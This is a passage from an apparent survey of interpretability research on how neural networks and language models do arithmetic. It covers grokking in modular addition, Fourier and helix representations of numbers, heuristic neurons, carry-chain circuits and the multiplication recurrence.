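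The argument is convincing at the level of a general plan, but it leaves out differences that matter. The pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers because of how it carries out the plan, so predicting a network's errors requires knowing which version it uses. Zhong and colleagues also found some networks whose number vectors formed lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

### How training finds the frequencies

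After Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies the finished network used, they looked for them earlier in training. They computed a "restricted loss" by keeping only those frequencies in the scores, and an "excluded loss" by removing only those frequencies and testing the network on its training examples. Restricted loss falls as the trigonometric circuit begins to work, and excluded loss rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

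For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorized. From then until epoch 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, although the ordinary test loss hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only in the next phase, up to epoch 14,000, when the network shed its memorized answers. The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual process.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the clean-up to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Weight decay favours the trigonometric circuit because it needs smaller parameters than a store of memorized answers. Their networks never generalized without weight decay or another form of regularization. This doesn't hold for every set-up, since the network in Power and colleagues' million-step run generalized without weight decay. But Power and colleagues also found weight decay especially effective,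 more than halving the data needed compared with most other changes they tried.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why a neuron settles on a particular frequency, using a simpler network with 512 neurons and p = 23. A neuron's random starting weights contain a small component of each of the 11 possible frequencies. Each component grows during training, and it grows faster if it is already large and if its phases are aligned, meaning that the phase of the neuron's output weights is twice that of its input weights. They prove that, from small starting weights, the component with the best combination of size and alignment outgrows the others exponentially and comes to dominate the neuron. They compare this to a lottery because the outcome depends on the random starting values.

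Each neuron contributes the useful cosine plus some unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase. With enough neurons at evenly spread phases, most of the unwanted terms cancel. For an idealized version of the network, He and colleagues prove that the remaining terms produce a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the network would give the highest score to 8 and raised scores to 6 and 10. The false peaks come from the same factor that weakens the pizza algorithm, but they are never high enough to change the answer.

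He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but slightly different ones. In their run, which used 75% of the pairs for training, the network first memorized its examples while its parameters grew. In the second stage the parameters kept growing, but weight decay pruned the losing frequencies in each neuron and the test loss dropped sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the parameters were already shrinking while the circuit formed. The two networks differ in design, size and the share of pairs used for training, so the order of events probably depends on the set-up.

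Weight decay also affects how long grokking takes. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites a theoretical result that networks with large starting parameters switch to a generalizing solution after a time proportional to log(α)/λ, where α is the scale of the starting parameters and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Halving the weight decay would double the wait. The paper also lists several competing explanations of grokking, not all of which are mutually exclusive.

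He and colleagues analysed the weights in terms of frequencies from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of the data to explain why frequencies matter in training. Adding a fixed a to every possible b shifts all the numbers around the circle by a places. Every such shift changes the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis only in phase. When the starting weights are small, the main part of each training update is built from these shifts, so it splits into a separate equation for each frequency.

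Their equations also explain how weight decay selects frequencies. In the simplest case, a frequency has the same strength z in a neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights, and the phases are aligned. Then z changes at the rate Cz² − λz, where C is a constant set by the data and λ is the strength of weight decay. The frequency grows if z is above λ/C and dies out if z is below it.

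Wang and colleagues tested different strengths of weight decay on data in which 10% of the training labels were random. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training labels, including the random ones, and got no unseen pairs right. At 0.0001, it learned the rule but also memorized the random labels. At 0.0005, it learned the rule without memorizing the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. The theory covers only the early part of training from small weights, but it fits these results well.

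### In what sense the result is exact

Testing can show that a network does modular addition exactly, because the task has a finite number of possible inputs, unlike ordinary addition. Modulo 113, there are only 12,769 pairs, and a computer can check them all in moments. Yip and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 until the networks got all 3,481 pairs right. Memorization can't explain results like this, because the networks saw only some of the pairs in training (80% in this case).

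The calculation inside the network is still approximate, since the sines and cosines are slightly off and the unwanted terms don't cancel completely. The answer is exactly right because the output is the number with the highest score, and errors too small to change which score is highest have no effect, just as rounding 6.98 to 7 removes a small error.

The network has learned addition only modulo 113. It has no token for 113 or any larger number, and its number vectors encode multiples of 2π/113. A person who understood the method could switch to p = 127 by changing one constant, but the network would have to be retrained. Asking whether it works for inputs of every length also means little here, because all its inputs have the same length. Giving every number of up to 20 digits its own token would require 10^20 tokens, so a network that adds long numbers has to work with digits and pass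 carries between them.

### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

Checking every input works for 12,769 pairs but quickly becomes impossible for larger tasks. If researchers understand a network's mechanism, they may be able to prove how accurate it is with much less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea on an even simpler task than modular addition, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The proofs use the known mechanism to simplify the network and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible, so the resulting figure is a guaranteed minimum.

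They compared proofs of different lengths on 151 small transformers:

| Type of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

This takes far less computation, but the guarantee is weaker. Gross and colleagues attribute the weakness to small deviations from the idealized mechanism. These mostly cancel in practice, but without a proof of why they cancel, the guarantee has to allow for them adding up, and the total soon becomes too large for it to be useful.

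Yip and colleagues applied the approach to the MLP in pizza networks. They showed that each neuron acts like one rectangle under a curve. Together, these rectangles approximate the area under the curve, which equals the score the network needs. This let them calculate an upper limit on the MLP's error without running every input. For their main network, the limit was 48–70% of the size of the correct signal, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3–5%. The explanation is therefore good enough to give a meaningful limit, but the proof accounts for only part of the network's precision. The proof also covers only the MLP, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

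Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained guarantees for whole networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their program builds an idealized version of the network and compares its margin on each pair of inputs with the largest possible difference between the ideal and real scores. The resulting guarantee never overstates the network's accuracy, even if the explanation used to build the idealized version is wrong. The program ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee, so the method is also a good test of whether an explanation is complete.

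None of these shorter proofs establishes exactness, since a 95% guarantee allows hundreds of wrong answers in a table of 14,400. Proofs that cover inputs of every length have needed a different approach. Compact proofs are also hard to extend to larger models because people have so far written them by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck and proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a second model that breaks a network's internal activity down into simpler features. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, compact proofs still worked only on small models.

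## How language models add in a single pass

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so the parts that do it are harder to isolate than in a network that only adds modulo 113. Most researchers have therefore studied short problems, such as 226 − 68 =, whose answer is one token. The model has to produce the answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps.

One group of researchers concluded that language models add in a single pass by using a large collection of heuristics, with no algorithm for arithmetic. Others, studying some of the same models, found a version of the trigonometric algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition.

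### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models: Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They tested all four basic operations and located the circuit by activation patching, which involves running a model on two problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, and copying one component's output from the second run into the first. If the model then becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component matters.

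In Llama 3 8B's arithmetic circuit, the first MLP processes each number at its own position. A few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) then copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. When the researchers replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. This figure is based on how close the right answer's score comes to the highest score, not on how often the model answers correctly.

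Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough. Many of them responded to patterns that a person can recognize:

- **Range:** a number or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even.
- **Digit pattern:** a number or the result has a certain digit in a certain place.
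- **Identical numbers:** the two numbers are equal.
- **Several results:** the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (found only for division).

A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one of these types. The matching was fairly generous, because a neuron counted as a match if a rule fitted at least 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly, and the program tried many versions of each rule. The 91% match rate is good evidence that the neurons respond to simple patterns, but many of them follow their rule only loosely.

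For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. The table shows how five such rules could select 158. The first is that neuron's rule, and the other four are made-up examples of types that Nikankin and colleagues found. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule for the result | 148 | 153 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
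|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 130 to 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Together, the rules give 158 the highest total, although none of them identifies it alone. Its lead is only one point, so 153 would tie with it if the neurons for even results failed to respond.

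Two ablation experiments tested whether a model's answers depend on these neurons. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems that the heuristic applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. In the second, they took one problem at a time and switched off neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. The second result is more convincing because it means that researchers can use the heuristics to predict which neurons a particular answer depends on.

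The evidence on errors is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics wasn't the cause. Together, those neurons added only slightly less to the right answer's score than they did in the problems it got right.

They also examined Pythia 6.9B at intervals during training, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign of one mechanism replacing another, unlike in grokking, where a general method replaces memorized answers. But the finished Pythia model got only 30% of their additions and 4% of their subtractions right, and a model that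 learned to add well might have developed differently.

### An estimate and a last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a clearer division of labour in GPT-2 XL, which they fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. The model got 99.74% of unseen problems right. To see how the answer developed, they applied the model's output layer to its intermediate vectors. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

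They then split each layer's effect on the scores of the candidate answers into waves of different periods. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers, and a wave with period 10 can raise the scores of all numbers ending in 8. Waves with longer periods raise the scores of all numbers near 108. The sum of the five strongest waves peaks at 108.

For the causal test, they filtered out either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones, and measured accuracy again.

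| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs evidently estimate the size of the sum. Attention and the MLPs both help find the remainders, but attention matters more. The model's errors also fit this explanation. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

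GPT-2 XL might not be typical, because it had been trained specifically to add. Zhou and colleagues also found short waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, when the prompt included four worked examples. They couldn't examine the internal workings of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but every error those models made was a multiple of 10, as we'd expect from a model that computes the last digit reliably but sometimes gets the size wrong.

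*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found by tracing how the model adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activity down into simpler features and drew a graph of how these affect one another. The graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit with features that work like entries in an addition table. For example, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

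An estimate that narrows the sum to any ten consecutive numbers is good enough, because only one of them ends in 5. If the first path puts the sum between 90 and 99, the answer has to be 95. This method doesn't explicitly carry a 1 from the units to the tens. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to only 8, but the estimate makes the answer 95 instead of 85.

A graph like this leaves out some of the model's activity, so it is a hypothesis about what the model does. The Anthropic researchers test their graphs by suppressing a group of features in the model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Zhou and colleagues used their filters to test the same idea more broadly, measuring the effect on a whole test set instead of a single sum.

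### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number. They describe each number a from 0 to 99 by nine values:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value gives the size of the number, and the other eight give its position on four circles. The number 47 is half a turn around the first circle, which has period 2, two-fifths of a turn around the second, seven-tenths around the third and 47 hundredths around the fourth. With only one circle, the numbers would form an ordinary helix, which winds around a line. The researchers call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

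To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers gave a model a problem such as a′ + b and replaced the vector for a′ with the vector that the formula predicts for a. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer to a + b by up to 7.21, depending on the layer. Inserting the real vector for a raised it by up to 8.34, so the formula's nine values account for most of the effect. A general-purpose statistical summary with nine dimensions raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. When the researchers fitted the helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

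They then traced the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14–18 create a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into scores for the possible answers. This is the clock algorithm with an added linear component that represents the size of each number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate an important step, how the MLPs combine the two helices, so they don't know whether GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Llama probably uses additional methods.

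A line is enough for addition in principle, but the one in GPT-J is too imprecise to add reliably. The numbers lie very close to a straight line in one direction (R² = 0.997). But when the researchers added numbers using only their positions along it, they got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Even small deviations from the line make neighbouring numbers hard to tell apart, and the circles with short periods keep neighbours well separated.

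The circles separate some wrong answers from the right one more clearly than others. Under the clock's scoring rule, an answer that is off by d scores 1 − cos(2πd/T) lower than the right answer on a circle with period T. The table shows the sum of these margins over the four circles, weighted equally.

| Size of error | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
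| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that is off by 10 has the same position as the right answer on three of the four circles, so its score is much closer to the right answer's score than that of an answer off by 1. GPT-J's errors follow this pattern. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

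A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether these errors were more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference and concluded that the errors arise when GPT-J converts the helix into an answer. GPT-J also tends to give smaller numbers higher scores, which would explain why its wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

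### Whether the accounts conflict

The bag of heuristics and the helix seem like opposite conclusions about nearly the same models, in large part because the researchers measured different things. Nikankin and colleagues described single neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described the vectors that many neurons read and write. A neuron that responds to even results can use the circle with period 2, and one that responds to results ending in 8 can use the circle with period 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs only the result's approximate size.

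A count of the heuristics supports this. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, classified a set of addition neurons in Llama 3 8B by the same method. The most common labels were a digit pattern in the result (808 neurons), a remainder of the result (596) and a range for the result (387), and a neuron could have several labels. The bag therefore consists largely of remainders and estimates of size, which the other accounts also describe. These labels refer to the result, so the network must have combined the two numbers, at least roughly, before such a neuron can respond. The heuristics therefore explain more about how the model settles on an answer than about how it adds.

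The best evidence connecting the two levels comes from calendar questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could find the answer by moving six places around it.

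To show this, they found which part of the model's vector at the last position holds the result, and copied that part from one problem to another. Copying it from 6 + 8 into any question about months tended to make the model answer February, and copying it from the August question into an ordinary addition problem tended to make it answer 14. For months in general, the second test produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The extra 100 makes sense if the model uses circles, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. The same method worked for weekdays and hours.

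Some of the model's calendar errors occur after it has added correctly. When it gave wrong answers to questions such as which month is twenty months after October, copying its intermediate result into an addition problem revealed the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds to the sum at its own period and writes to the circle with the same period. The outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. Rules that look like heuristics on their own, such as one period-2 neuron's response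 to odd sums, are therefore parts of an orderly calculation.

The neurons may also perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each neuron in this type of MLP multiplies two quantities. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a quantity that depends on one input by one that depends on the other, which is the kind of product the trigonometric identities require. In ordinary addition, both quantities depend on both numbers, so it is less clear how the neurons combine the numbers.

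The order in which information appears across the model's layers also suggests an organized process. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from each layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The probes could identify carries and the sum almost perfectly by layer 19, but the individual digits of the answer only in later layers. The right token usually became the model's top choice around layer 30 of 32. However, a probe can show only that information is present, and Yan didn't test whether the model uses the carries. They may be a by-product, since they became readable at about the same layer as the sum.

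Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. They found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results also show that the helix is incomplete. It is a good description of how these models add, but it explains much less about the rest of their arithmetic. For integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the general-purpose summary had a stronger effect than the helix.

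An orderly method can still be approximate, so settling this question wouldn't show whether the models add exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 6.9B 77.2%, so none of them adds even two-digit numbers exactly in a single pass. Accuracy also depends on the problems and the prompt. GPT-J got 23% of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions.

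### Where the circles come from

Periodic number vectors are very common, but not all of them are useful. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

They then trained several kinds of network on the same text. An LSTM, an older design, developed a stronger wave with period 10 than a transformer did. Yet a probe could read the last digit of a number well from the transformer's vectors and no better than chance from the LSTM's. A peak in a Fourier plot is therefore weak evidence that a model uses circles to calculate, and the main evidence comes from experiments that intervene in the model.

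Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone and found that the features the networks learned depended on how the numbers were tokenized. They used tokens of up to three digits, as Llama 3 does. With numbers of up to nine digits, which can take three tokens, the networks consistently developed usable features with periods 2, 5 and 10. With sums up to 999, where every number was one token, the features varied with the training method and the random starting point. One of these networks grokked, and another never learned to generalize.

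Their explanation is that long sums force the network to do modular addition. If two three-digit tokens are 700 and 600, the matching answer token is 300 (or 301 with a carry), and the extra thousand passes to the next token. Each answer token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. When the whole sum fits into one token, it never wraps around, so there is no particular reason for circles to develop. Networks trained on base-15 addition instead developed features with periods 3, 5 and 15.

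This helps to explain an earlier result. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on their one-token sums, and it developed no Fourier features. It reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the version pretrained on text, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 model reached only 54% from scratch. When they gave the smaller model fixed number vectors from a model trained on text, it got every test problem right in all five runs. So the useful circles in that model came from ordinary text, and training on addition taught the rest of the network to use them.

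### Numerals, words and code

If a model had separate heuristics for each way of writing a problem, its skill at arithmetic would be very shallow. Format does affect accuracy. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same multiplications in three formats, and it got 97% right when they were written as Python code, 75% as plain numerals and 65% as word problems.

Even so, the important neurons overlap considerably across formats. Naganna and colleagues found a set that mattered in all three. This set was enough to preserve most of the model's performance when attention and the earlier layers were left intact, and removing it severely reduced performance. They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. When they drew the shared set from about the top 50 neurons per layer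 in each format, this corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that a model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment is strong evidence that the formats share neurons for producing the answer, but weaker evidence about what causes the errors, because the copied activity comes from later layers and may already contain the right answer. Copying it could then correct a mistake that began anywhere earlier in the network, such as in reading the word problem.

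The neurons carry over from numerals to words and code better than their exact roles do. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, though the figure for addition was 53.9%. The labels in any two formats overlapped by 75% on average.

### Shortcuts in multiplication

Evidence for shortcuts is stronger in multiplication than in addition. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models quickly learned the first and last digits of a product but struggled with the middle ones, a U-shaped pattern.

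Deng and colleagues divided multiplication into small mappings from a few input digits to one output digit. In 47 × 36, the last digit of the answer, 2, depends only on 7 × 6. The middle digits of a longer product depend on many more input digits. The models' accuracy on each digit closely matches how well the simplest mappings predict it. The researchers conclude that models first learn mappings with few inputs and then add more complicated ones, without ever learning the algorithm for multiplication.

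The match supports their account of the order of learning. It is weaker evidence about what a model finally learns, because the middle digits require the most work in the school method, and a network gradually learning the proper steps might well get them right last too.

### Short sums and larger models

Most of these studies cover only answers that fit in one token, which limits them to numbers below about 1,000. The largest open model studied has 70 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small commercial model from 2024, so none of this work describes the strongest models of late 2026, which may have learned better methods. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues identified their circuits from problems the models got right, so their results are less informative about errors.

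Even in these models, the mechanism may not extend to longer numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. They also point out that a model like Gemma 2, which gives each digit its own token, needs another method to combine digits into numbers. When a sum spans several tokens, estimating the total and finding the last digit is not enough, because the model also has to find every digit in between and account for carries from tokens further right.

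## Why carries and multiplication are hard to learn

Language models usually write the leading digit of a sum first, and that digit can depend on every column. In 4,827 + 3,176, the thousands sum to 7, but the answer is 8,003, because a carry from the units passes through the tens and hundreds, which both sum to 9. If the second number were 3,172, no carry would start in the units and the answer would be 7,999. The network therefore has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. If it wrote the units first, each digit would depend only on its own column and the carry from the previous one.

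### Looking ahead one column

Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models look ahead one column, a method that would fail in cases like this. To test whether models use it, they gave five sets of 100 three-digit sums to Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit per token. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Tens column | Carry from the units | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
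|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 100% | 100% |
| 8 or less | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| 10 or more | No | 100% | 99% |
| 9 | Yes | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | No | 71% | 86% |

Both models were nearly perfect unless the tens summed to 9, which is good evidence that they rely mostly on the next column. But a rule that ignored the units would average about 50% over the last two rows, whatever it predicted. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so they must use some information from the units.

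Llama 3 8B, which has to produce all three digits in one token, got almost all of these sums right. It had trouble with carries between tokens. On six-digit sums, it often got the last digit of the first token wrong when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds.

Adding more numbers at once makes a short lookahead less useful, because the carry can be larger than 1. With four numbers, it can be anything from 0 to 3, so the carry out of a column is uncertain whenever the column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. This happens in 30% of random columns, compared with 10% for two numbers. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy on whole answers fell from 98% for two numbers to 55% for four. The short lookahead can't be the only cause, because Gemma got the units digit, which doesn't need a carry, right in only 73% of the four-number sums.

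### Circuits that resolve carry chains

Small networks trained only on arithmetic show which parts of addition are hard to learn. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums. It learned the units digit first, and its loss was noisiest on sums where a column both received a carry and passed one on. They attribute this to the attention heads, each of which attends to only three adjacent digits, like the made-up adder with its limited window.

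A second layer helps with carries. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that in two-layer networks, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, while the second detects where a carry is needed and applies it.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Their one-layer network got about 1.3% of five-digit sums wrong. Giving one-layer networks more examples of long carry chains sped up training but did not improve accuracy, whereas using two layers with three attention heads each improved it substantially. For the deeper networks, they also altered 60% of the training problems to make rare cases more common, for example by changing digits so that more columns summed to 9. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than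 10 errors on a million test problems.

All 27 accurate networks that could add contained the same basic circuit. It sorts each column into three classes: 0 if the digits sum to 8 or less, 1 if they sum to 10 or more, and U (uncertain) if they sum to 9.

The units column never receives a carry, so it counts as 0 if its digits sum to 9. The circuit then combines the class X of one column with the class Y of the columns to its right:

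TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

In other words, an uncertain column takes its answer from the right. The table applies this to 4,827 + 3,176.

| Column | Column sum | Class | Resolved carry to the left | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tens | 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | U | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 7 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The classes can be combined in any grouping, so the network can start before it reads the units. As it reads the second number from left to right, it can combine the hundreds and tens into a single U. When it reaches the units, U and 1 give 1, so the thousands receive a carry.

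To test this explanation, Quirke and colleagues copied internal activity between problems that differed only in the deciding carry. This changed only the digit that the carry should affect. In a five-digit network, they also kept only the 48 of 152 components that belonged to the circuit and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, or 62% under a harsher form of ablation. When they kept 48 random components instead, accuracy fell to zero.

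The networks don't match the algorithm perfectly. The algorithm resolves every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, but in the networks the resolved carries appeared only when they were needed for the answer digits. The delay was two tokens in the five-digit networks and three in an eight-digit one.

The algorithm is exact for numbers of any length, but the 14-digit adder made 199 errors on a million problems, and each network learned to add numbers of only one length.

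Subtraction follows the same pattern, except that a column is uncertain when its two digits are equal, because it then borrows only if the column to its right does. Subtraction was harder to learn on its own, and only two of the seven subtraction-only networks were accurate enough to be among the 29. Networks that learned both operations used many of the same components for each.

So transformers can resolve long carry chains even when they write the leading digit first. Mistral and Gemma probably learned a weaker method because long carry chains are rare in ordinary text, so looking further ahead would have done little to reduce their training loss.

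### Stages of failure on longer sums

A network can see every rule of column addition in training and still fail on slightly longer numbers. In column addition, each step takes two digits and an incoming carry, which makes only 200 possible combinations. The 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 contain all of them. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all of these sums and tested them on three-digit ones. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) Shintani then added training examples to repair one problem at a time, which revealed four stages:

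1. **Layout.** The network got 92% of sums right in the familiar format, such as 49+07=056, but only 0.08% when the same sums had an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056. Other ways of encoding positions didn't solve this. Including the longer format in training raised accuracy on it to 44%, but the network still got no genuine three-digit sums right unless they had a carry into the hundreds or thousands.
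2. **Carry flag.** In sums of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise. The network continued to treat it this way in three-digit sums. Targeted examples largely corrected this, while the same amount of extra familiar data did not.
3. **Recombination.** The network now often got the first two digits right but attached the wrong last two. Examples that taught the last digits together with the correct first ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries, compared with 31–42% for a control group.
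4. **Tens digit.** In a larger network, 95–97% of the remaining errors with correct first digits affected only the tens. These digits tended to be too low when the tens sent no carry and too high when they did. Further examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

The first stage is the most informative because it involves no new arithmetic. The later stages show only the errors that remained after extra training, so they don't show what the network could learn from two-digit sums alone. The original network also made mistakes on two-digit sums, so some of its later errors may come from a poorly learned rule rather than a failure to extend a good one.

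### The multiplication recurrence

Multiplication has carries too, but each column adds several products instead of two digits. Let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. For each column k:

- column sum: s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k
- digit of the answer: c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10
- carry to the next column: r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_{k−1}) / 10⌋, with r_{−1} = 0

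For 12 × 34, the digits are a_0 = 2, a_1 = 1, b_0 = 4 and b_1 = 3.

| Column k | Column sum s_k | Carry in | Total | Digit c_k | Carry out r_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When multiplying longer numbers, the middle columns need the most work. If both numbers have four digits, the thousands digit of the answer, c_3, depends on four digit products in its own column and six more from the lower columns, through the carry. Carries can be as large as 35, so a column's carry can't simply be classed as 0, 1 or uncertain, as it can in addition.

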